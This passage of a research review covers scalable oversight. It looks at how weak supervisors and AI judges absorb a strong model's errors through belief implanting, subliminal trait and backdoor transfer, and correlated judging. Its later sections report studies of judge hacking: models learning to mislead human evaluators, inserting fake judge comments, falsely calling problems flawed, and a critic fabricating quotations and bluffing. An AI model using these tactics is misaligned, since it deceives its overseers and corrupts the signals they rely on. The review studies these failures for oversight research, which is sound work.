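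People can learn good habits in the same way. In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, again before seeing the algorithm's estimate. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points shifted their own estimates by about 2 points, or by 5 when they worked longer and only with that algorithm. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

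The AI was present throughout these tasks, so they show that people learned from it but not how long they retained what they learned. The face experiment also covers only one round of the loop, because it ends with the second group of people and does not train another network on their answers. As with the tissue samples, these two tasks did not involve arguments.

### False statements in a model's training text

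Language models trained on text that asserts a false claim can learn to repeat the claim and reason from it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers have a model write many news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true. They then train another model to predict this text word by word.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares training a model on a false fact with putting the fact in its prompt. The researchers made 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. They also trained a model to treat whatever facts its prompt contained as true. That worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but when a user argued back over several turns, the facts from the prompt held up less well than those trained into the weights. If supervisors behave the same way, a developer who finds a trained-in error may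 not be able to remove it just by explaining the mistake.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns against assuming that such a model believes what its documents said. The model may be playing a role, or may assert the claim only in some contexts. A wrong label does the same harm whether or not the supervisor believes it. But if the supervisor asserts the false claim only in some contexts, it could pass a test of its knowledge and still apply the claim when it labels answers.

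In *Believe It or Not* (2025), whether a claim took hold depended most on whether the documents agreed with one another and clearly reinforced it. It made little difference whether they attributed the claim to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody. Earlier work had suggested that models learn during training to trust reliable-looking documents more, but this tendency did little to protect them here.

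This matters for debate because its transcripts contain falsehoods by design, usually alongside their refutations. In the electromagnet example, the false explanation appears next to the sound one. What a supervisor learns from a transcript depends on which words it is trained to predict. Lang and colleagues' supervisors read the debates but were trained to predict only the true label, so training did not reward them for reproducing the false speech.

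If developers instead train a supervisor to predict the whole transcript, it practices producing the false explanation as well as the sound one, and the refutation is just more text to predict. Training only on the winner's speeches solves this if the judge chose the right winner, but otherwise the supervisor learns the falsehood without its refutation.

A refutation may still weaken the falsehood beside it, because the learner absorbs a claim best when documents agree about it. Debaters contradict each other about a disputed claim, so it should be harder to implant than one that thousands of documents repeat. A false statement that neither debater disputes may be more dangerous, because it could recur unopposed in many transcripts, which is much closer to the conditions in which implanting beliefs works best.

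### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can also pick up a trait from text that says nothing about it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
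2. Throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining replies. The student starts as the same model, but without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students trained on a million number sequences written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A student built on the same Qwen model named the cat as its favorite animal in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A student built on a Llama model did so in only a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

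The usual explanation for this difference is that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. The instruction to love cats pushes the teacher in that direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers moves in the same direction, and if it shares the teacher's base model, that direction also corresponds to loving cats. In support of this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that directions taken from one model helped predict the number sequences of another variant in the same family, but this did not work between different families.

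A shared base model makes the transfer much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what small teacher and student models had in common, and counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than any untreated control. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students did, and the typical gain was 35 percentage points. When they shared their starting weights but had seen their original training data in a different order, the figures were 47% and 6 points. When they shared neither, the figures were 19% and under 1 point.

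Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when they trained all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters.

The effect can also depend on the prompt. One student model in Nief and colleagues' study mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when its prompt opened with the same standard instruction as in training, and in about 13% when that instruction was missing. A developer who tested a supervisor with a different prompt from the one used in training could miss such a trait.

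### Why reading the arguments would not reveal it

*Beyond Owls* (2026) comes closer to the case of a supervisor, since a love of cats is harmless and lists of numbers are not arguments. Its teacher had learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A student built on the same base model then trained on the teacher's written answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, and its letter counting improved by 16.8 percentage points. A control student that trained on the base model's answers to the same instructions did not improve. The paper also finds that backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, can pass between models. For a supervisor, a backdoor might be a tendency to approve any answer that contains a certain phrase.

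The teacher's answers in this experiment would have looked to a reader like ordinary replies to ordinary requests. A strong model's arguments could look just as harmless. A fact-checker or a debate opponent might find every sentence true and every step valid, and a supervisor trained to imitate the arguments could still acquire one of the model's traits.

In some cases the signal appears only across many pieces of text. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher had begun a reply with each number. They then took replies from an ordinary model and replaced every number with a random one drawn at those frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in their Pythia models, but only 5–36% in their OLMo models. To notice this pattern, a reader would have to compare thousands of replies with those of a normal model. In arguments, the equivalent might be a slight preference for certain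 words.

In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for each next word. The preference still passed to the student, even though the researchers had removed text that mentioned the animal. The probabilities carried part of the preference, because leaving out animal names when comparing the two models' probabilities greatly reduced the effect.

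Other tools may detect traits that people miss when reading the training text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the trait a student acquired from the changes in its weights, without looking at the text. It also cites researchers who recovered a trait from the text by automatically searching for a prompt that would account for the text. Ignoring the few words or numbers on which teachers with different traits would disagree removes most of the effect.

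Subliminal learning requires the student to train on the teacher's output or probabilities, so a supervisor with fixed weights that only reads an argument isn't exposed to it. A supervisor that learns to predict true labels from arguments isn't trained to imitate them. The risk is highest when developers train a copy of the strong model on the strong model's arguments and then use the copy as a judge or critic.

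Choosing a supervisor with a different base model should help. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from another model family gained nothing from the letter-counting teacher, scoring 9.5% against its control's 9.3%. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites other work in which influence passed between families through natural language, which can carry meaning across models. Arguments are natural language, so a different base model may protect a supervisor less well than the experiments with numbers suggest. None of these experiments used a supervisor as the student or tested whether a tendency to approve wrong answers can be passed on.

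## When the supervisor shares the strong model's errors

A supervisor can pick up a strong model's errors without training on the model's text. If it adopts the model's answer whenever the argument sounds better than its own reasoning, it will do better where the model is right and worse where the model is wrong. When the model is usually right, the supervisor's overall accuracy rises, but it stops catching the model's mistakes.

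In this invented example, a strong model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Its arguments raise the supervisor's accuracy from 70% to 85%.

| Questions the supervisor gets right | Strong model right (90) | Strong model wrong (10) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| After reading arguments | 84 | 1 | 85 |

The unaided supervisor is a poor check on the strong model because it rejects 26 correct answers, but it also rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones. After reading arguments, it rejects only 1 of those 10. Of the 15 mistakes it now makes, 9 are on questions the strong model also gets wrong, compared with the one or two expected by chance. If developers train the strong model on the supervisor's new labels, 9 of the 10 labels that could have corrected the model will instead mark its wrong answers as correct.

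### How a better supervisor can train a worse student

In weak-to-strong training, the student can beat its supervisor only by departing from the supervisor's labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound that links the student's improvement to the size of this departure. Let $f$ be the true answers, $g$ the supervisor's labels and $s$ the student's answers after training on those labels. Then

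$$\lVert s - f \rVert^2 \le \lVert g - f \rVert^2 - \lVert s - g \rVert^2$$

where each term is an average squared difference over all questions. The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between the two. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The answers are numbers, and squared difference measures the error.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, so the average of any two is also one it can learn. This holds if developers train only the model's last linear layer.
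- One of those functions gives the true answers exactly.
- Training finds the function closest to the supervisor's labels over all questions, and not merely over a sample.

The proof assumes nothing about the supervisor's errors.

In the linear case, the bound is exact. Suppose the student can learn any weighted sum of some fixed features, and call this set of functions $S$. Split the supervisor's error, $e = g - f$, into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that lies in $S$ and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ at right angles to everything in $S$. Since $f$ is in $S$, so is $f + e_{\text{in}}$. For any function $h$ in $S$, Pythagoras' theorem gives

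$$\lVert g - h \rVert^2 = \lVert e_{\text{out}} \rVert^2 + \lVert f + e_{\text{in}} - h \rVert^2$$

Training makes this as small as possible, so the student learns $s = f + e_{\text{in}}$. The student's error, $\lVert e_{\text{in}} \rVert^2$, is exactly the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between them, $\lVert e_{\text{out}} \rVert^2$. For other convex sets, the angle at $s$ can be more than a right angle, and the student's error may then be smaller than this difference.

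The numbers below illustrate the linear case and do not come from any experiment.

| | Supervisor's error | Disagreement | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| With arguments | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The arguments made the supervisor more accurate but its student less accurate. They removed 0.07 of error that the student would have filtered out anyway, and added 0.02 of error that the student copies. Arguments help the student only if they reduce the supervisor's error by more than they reduce the disagreement between supervisor and student.

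One reason to expect arguments to have this effect is that the strong model can already represent any mistake the supervisor picks up from it. If the strong model is also the student, that mistake belongs to $e_{\text{in}}$. The supervisor's own mistakes may follow patterns that the student can't easily reproduce. But arguments can also correct mistakes in $e_{\text{in}}$, so the reversal isn't inevitable. Debate slightly improved the students in the experiment by Lang and colleagues.

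The bound is only approximate in practice. Charikar and colleagues tested it by training a larger model to predict properties of molecules from each of eight smaller supervisors in turn. On one dataset, the students' true errors were 3–19% higher than the supervisor's error minus the disagreement, so a reversal as small as the one in the table could be too small to detect. The bound was still useful for choosing between students, since the student with the lowest bound also had the lowest true error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, which is closer to what a judge does.

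Disagreement doesn't always help the student. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the student had the worse internal representation, the disagreement matched the accuracy the student lost. In the formula from Li and Cai given earlier, the student also has an error $A$ that remains even with true labels, and it does worse than its supervisor whenever $A$ is larger than $\lVert e_{\text{out}} \rVert^2$.

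### Which errors students copy

In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right, so the students must have copied some of the errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then started to fall before it had seen all the labels once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap on language tasks, but finding the peak requires true labels.

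Larger students copied fewer errors, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers reduced copying further. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the added term raised the median performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

These supervisors had never read their students' arguments, so their mistakes could not have come from those arguments. If a supervisor is wrong because the strong model persuaded it, the strong model's own answer is usually wrong too, and rewarding confidence in that answer would reinforce the mistake.

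*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) identifies more precisely which errors a student copies, by comparing the main patterns in each model's internal representation of the data. The harmful errors fall among patterns that the student represents well and the supervisor doesn't. On new questions, the student doesn't reproduce errors outside its own main patterns, even if it fitted them perfectly in training. In tests that included 52 language models, a measure based on this comparison predicted trends in students' performance without using true labels.

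*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compares models by their answers instead. Simple agreement is misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. The researchers start from a measure that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

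Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If the two models match on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

They then trained students on weak labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The more similar the supervisor and the untrained student were on a task, the less the student gained (correlation −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects the gap in accuracy between the two models. With that gap held constant, the correlation was −0.35, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. These results don't prove that similarity reduces the gain, because nobody has found a way to make a model less similar to another without also changing what it can do.

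The same experiment shows what an independent supervisor contributes. Students trained on weak labels correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the strong model got wrong even after training on true labels. These students had therefore learned something that the strong model did not learn from true labels. If arguments lead a supervisor to give up correct answers like these, it no longer makes that contribution.

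Similarity between models also biases judging directly. All nine judges in the study favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, when Qwen2.5-72B marked free-text answers without an answer key, it passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had answered more of the multiple-choice versions correctly (51% against 41%).

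Li and Cai prove that giving the most weight to the most accurate of several weak supervisors can be arbitrarily far from the best choice, because accuracy also counts errors that the student would filter out. In a simulated group of supervisors with structured errors, accuracy and value to the student had a rank correlation of only 0.34. All their experiments are synthetic, so it is unclear how often accuracy is a poor guide for developers who use real models.

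### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared evidence can also make a supervisor overconfident. Suppose a person is 70% sure of an answer, and an AI that has looked at exactly the same evidence agrees. The agreement adds no new evidence, so the person should stay at 70%. A person who treats it as new evidence squares their odds (70/30, or 2.33) and becomes 84% sure.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, build a model of this mistake. The person and the AI each see some clues about a yes-or-no question, and a share $\lambda$ of the AI's clues are ones the person already has. The amounts of evidence they hold are $\tau_H$ for the person and $\tau_A$ for the AI. A person who neglects the overlap simply adds the AI's evidence to their own, multiplied by a level of trust $\beta$. The pair is then less accurate than the person alone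 if

$$\frac{\tau_A}{\tau_H} < \frac{\beta + 2\lambda - 2}{\beta}$$

With full trust ($\beta = 1$) and 90% overlap, the threshold is 0.8. Suppose the person alone is right 76.0% of the time. An AI with no evidence doesn't change that. As the AI becomes more capable, the pair's accuracy at first falls, because the person counts more evidence twice and gains little that is new. Accuracy is lowest, at 75.1%, when the AI is right 64.7% of the time. It then rises, returning to 76.0% when the AI is right 73.6% of the time.

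The right-hand side of the inequality is never greater than 1, so the pair can do worse than the person alone only if the AI has less evidence than the person. Scalable oversight deals with cases where the AI has more evidence, and even in this example the loss is less than one percentage point. For a weak supervisor, the false confidence probably matters more than this loss, especially if developers keep only the most confident labels for training.

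The data that Kong and colleagues analyse also show that AI helped people. In 2,199 cases where people answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's answer, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. People gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and the data did not fit the idea that people ignore overlap completely. This is compatible with the over-reliance found in other experiments, since people can give an adviser too little weight on average and still follow it too often when it is wrong.

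The estimated overlap was small, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. It was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. People who had learned a subject from the same model would presumably overlap with it more.

### Adding more judges

Developers can try to make up for an unreliable judge by asking several and taking the majority verdict. Nine judges who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, will produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. If their errors are correlated, $k$ judges are worth only

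$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. However many judges a developer adds, the panel is never worth more than $1/\rho$.

Several papers have measured these correlations. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) queried the same model repeatedly, with some randomness in its replies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used models from seven families. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined different models and prompts to label products for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten models compare pairs of chatbot replies.

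| Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five votes from one Qwen3 model (Yang and colleagues) | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
| Five votes from one MiniMax model (Yang and colleagues) | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Ten models (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.21 | 3.5 |

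Yang and colleagues report that the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on one dataset rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. This is an odd illustration of correlated votes, because independent votes from a judge that is usually wrong would have lowered the accuracy. Their better evidence is that predictions of single-model panels' accuracy were off by about 8 or 9 points, depending on the dataset, when they assumed independent votes, and by less than 1 point when they allowed for the correlation.

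Mixing models from different families reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. The mixed panels that Yang and colleagues tested did worse than independent judges would have. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer. The paper that introduced the similarity measure found the same trend among 130 models, even when comparing only models from different developers.

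Kohli's nine judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Some items were hard for all the judges, but this explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would give. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed on many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

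A majority vote can discard many correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a set of legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

A developer without true labels can't tell which judge is best, so a panel may still be a sensible choice. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members. But unanimity is much weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests, and correlated errors may be why majority voting didn't help the model judges who read debates in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. When all the judges read the same argument, its flaws are another source of shared errors. Training each supervisor on different debates, as Lang and colleagues did, reduces the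 effect of one badly argued debate, but not the effect of a mistake the strong model makes every time.

### Telling shared knowledge from shared error

Assistance is meant to make the supervisor's judgments converge somewhat with the strong model's. A supervisor that learns from the model how electromagnets work will rightly agree with it more often. More agreement is therefore not a sign of corruption, and neither is a high correlation between their errors.

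*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), for example, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions about future events. Some of this correlation would appear even if the models shared no bias. If three forecasters each give a hard-to-predict event a 50% chance, they will all be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, whatever happens.

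Spiro's second study separates knowledge from error better. It tested whether human forecasters moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared, using 179 questions that were open both before and after its launch. They did, but the models were often right, so Spiro used a regression to estimate movement towards the true outcome and movement towards the models' views separately. Once the analysis accounted for movement towards the truth, the models' influence was small and could have been due to chance. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it had no data on which forecasters had consulted a model. The method would work better in an experiment that randomly chose which supervisors received arguments.

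A simpler approach is to ignore the questions that both the supervisor and the strong model get right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer among the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. In the example at the start of this section, that share rises from 4 in 36 to 9 in 16. The table there also shows that the supervisor gained 20 right answers where the strong model was right, which is shared knowledge, and lost 5 where the strong model was wrong, which is shared error.

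Experiments that assign a model to defend a wrong answer can't measure the effect of shared errors, because the model might have answered correctly on its own. Researchers need questions that the strong model gets wrong without being told to, and these are scarce when the model is good.

Developers can get by with fewer true labels by having the supervisor answer every question both with and without the arguments, then checking only the questions where its answer changed. In the example, that could be as few as 25 of the 100, including the five where the arguments changed the supervisor's answer from right to wrong.

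## When the arguing model is trained to win the supervisor's approval

In most of the experiments so far, the supervisor's verdict had no effect on the strong model. If developers use verdicts as rewards, each verdict changes what the model writes next.

Training of this kind can raise approval in two ways. The model can get more answers right, or it can get more of its wrong answers approved. If $a$ is the share of answers that are right, $T$ the share of right answers the judge approves and $F$ the share of wrong ones it approves, then

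$$\text{approval} = aT + (1-a)F$$

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the judge approves 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The judge then approves 69% of its answers overall. If the model got another 5 questions in 100 right, its approval rate would rise by about 3 points. If it instead wrote more persuasively, so that the judge approved 40% of its wrong answers, the rate would rise by 4 points. Training favours whichever change is easier to find, so judge hacking can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

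The resulting mistakes can look ordinary. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school arithmetic with another model's approval as the reward. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The trained model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model almost five times its size, accepted the solution.

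Persuasive habits may also be easier to learn than correct answers, because they carry over from one question to the next. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a model on fewer mathematics problems, what it learned from true answers carried over much less well to new problems, but its ability to convince an AI judge carried over almost as well as before. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on every question, while each problem requires different mathematics.

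A model can exploit only the weaknesses it happens to try. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which weakness a model would exploit first. For each kind of empty answer, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. This prediction was right in all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited the judge, while a prediction from the acceptance rate alone was right in 6. They had planted the habit of giving such answers beforehand, because the model hardly ever gave them by itself.

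A fixed judge makes more mistakes during such training because the model learns to write arguments that exploit the judge's weaknesses. The judge itself doesn't change, so it would do as well as it did at the start on the model's old arguments. A judge that learns from the results can change its standards. It may improve, like the verifiers that Kirchner and colleagues retrained on true labels, or it may learn from verdicts that the model's arguments have already distorted. Almost all the experiments below use a fixed judge.

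### False approvals by people

The best-known evidence about people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Human judgements were too expensive to use as rewards, so they used automatic substitutes. A reward model trained on human judgements scored the answers. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

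35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged answers the model gave before and after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
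| Reading, reward model for general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 points on reading questions with the first reward model and by 18.3 on programs, while the answers barely improved. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, including economic statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

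In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report a serious flaw in the study's code. For the reading task, the training program cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the passage. The arguing model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it.

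Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with a newer model that could reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or its reasoning must explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, though they found that its training program had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

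The evaluators approved more wrong answers after training, so the study still shows that a model can learn to mislead people when its reward can't detect its errors. It gives little evidence of how often this happens when the model and the reward model have the information they need. A reward model that never sees the passage resembles a supervisor that can't check an answer, but the strong model is supposed to have more information than its supervisor, and this one usually had too little to answer.

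### Training with and without an opponent

An opponent could make a model's errors more damaging by pointing them out to the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model that argued about stories a GPT-4 judge couldn't read. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech, and training favoured the one that made the judge more confident in the model's side. One copy of the model trained by debating itself, and another trained as a consultant with no opponent. The rewards did not depend on which answer was right, and the judge stayed fixed during training.

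Both copies became more persuasive. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while consultancy training had no clear effect on it. The debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The consultant seems to have quoted less and repeated itself more. In its second speech, 98% of the quoted material came from its first.

Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to a different judge, GPT-4o. The debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with this one (correlation 0.98), but this was much less true of the consultants (0.51). The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against.

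Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from showing the judge the case for each answer, and little came from refutation. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant and 77% with debate. When the judge read speeches for both answers by consultants who had not seen each other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time.

The researchers assigned the sides in this experiment and measured how well the judge chose between them, but developers who train a model this way mainly want its own answers to improve.

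### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Brown-Cohen and Kenton tested that more directly. Their strong model was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash and solved competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the new test problems. The strong model started slightly below that but soon passed it.

They compared three kinds of training:

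- **Judge alone:** "Alice" writes a solution, and the judge reads it and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in favour.
- **Debate:** "Bob" criticises the solution before the judge votes. If Alice receives $r$, Bob receives $1-r$. The same model plays both parts and learns from both.
- **True answers:** A program compares Alice's answer with the known one, and no judge takes part.

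In the first two, the true answers served only to measure progress. To measure how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, Brown-Cohen and Kenton used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = (T - F)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}$$

Here $a$ is again the share of answers that are right, $T$ and $F$ are the shares of right and wrong answers the judge approves, and $p$ is the share it approves overall. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. In an invented example, 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves 63 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.69. If the model then learns to get 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones approved, its reward rises from 69% to 92%, but the judge's MCC falls to 0.29.

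In training with the judge alone, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the share of correct solutions peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Debate | 74.7% | Stays close to the peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

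Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. This figure isn't comparable with the performance gap recovered in earlier experiments, which was measured from the weak supervisor's own accuracy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the result looks more certain than it is because the statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The two-point difference between the peaks probably matters less than what happens afterwards, because a developer without true answers may train well past the peak.

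The solutions also show how Alice hacked the judge. When there was no critic, Alice began adding fake comments from the judge or Bob. About 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Alice also claimed that some problems were flawed. The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not use most of these tactics in the debates, though the solutions still skipped steps and occasionally called the problem flawed.

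### A critic that hacks the judge

Bob's behaviour was less reassuring. One version of Bob was told to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another was told to give the strongest evidence against Alice. The reward overrode the instruction to be honest, and after training both versions almost never conceded and often quibbled about the wording of the problem.

When Brown-Cohen and Kenton weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, Bob began bluffing. Bob's critiques regularly used bold type and capital letters, fabricated quotations, and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Allowing Alice to reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost up to the level reached in debate with the normal judge, although Alice's replies also became more aggressive.

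All these debates depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won almost every time. The judge was biased towards longer text, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. They think judge hacking is the default result of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the players. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

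They also used true answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or opposing her. Bob learned this only slowly, but learned well when rewarded just for labelling solutions as right or wrong. Bob could therefore recognise errors but had trouble persuading the judge of them, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or because the judge rarely changed them.

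### Better answers from a misled judge

In a concurrent experiment that Brown-Cohen and Kenton discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that judge hacking got worse under debate training while the solutions improved. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions as the critic learned to denounce them in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would first agree with a solution, then attack it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

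The solutions could still improve because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the critic is so effective that the judge approves only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are poor, but a right solution still receives four times as much reward as a wrong one on average. Without a critic, the judge might approve 95% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones, so being right would hardly affect the reward.

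False rejections may therefore do less damage in training than false approvals. In one DeepMind run that supports this, Brown-Cohen and Kenton told Bob to mislead the weakened judge. The judge believed many of the errors Bob invented, yet Alice's answers improved about as much as usual. But if the critic wins every time, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, and the model writing them has nothing to learn from. That may be why accuracy collapsed when Bob's critiques had no word limit.

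The experiments also differed in how much their models had left to learn. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems in the easier dataset. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's hidden reasoning to 768 tokens. Part of the improvement may have come from the model learning to work within that limit, which it could do even if the judge was badly misled.

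### Selecting arguments without training

Gould and colleagues (2026) at the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to predict the effects of training. Their strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model judged the debates. The researchers then calculated how accurate the solutions would be if the strong model always submitted the most persuasive of several attempts. Generating the text cost about $500 per question, so they used only 28 questions in their main experiment.

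When the judge worked alone, selecting more persuasive solutions lowered accuracy on programming problems and formal proofs but raised it by about 20 percentage points on visual puzzles. Adding a critic prevented most of the loss in accuracy on the programs and proofs. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no detectable difference, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough. Elasky and colleagues found that critics without special training help only if they are better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks what they say.

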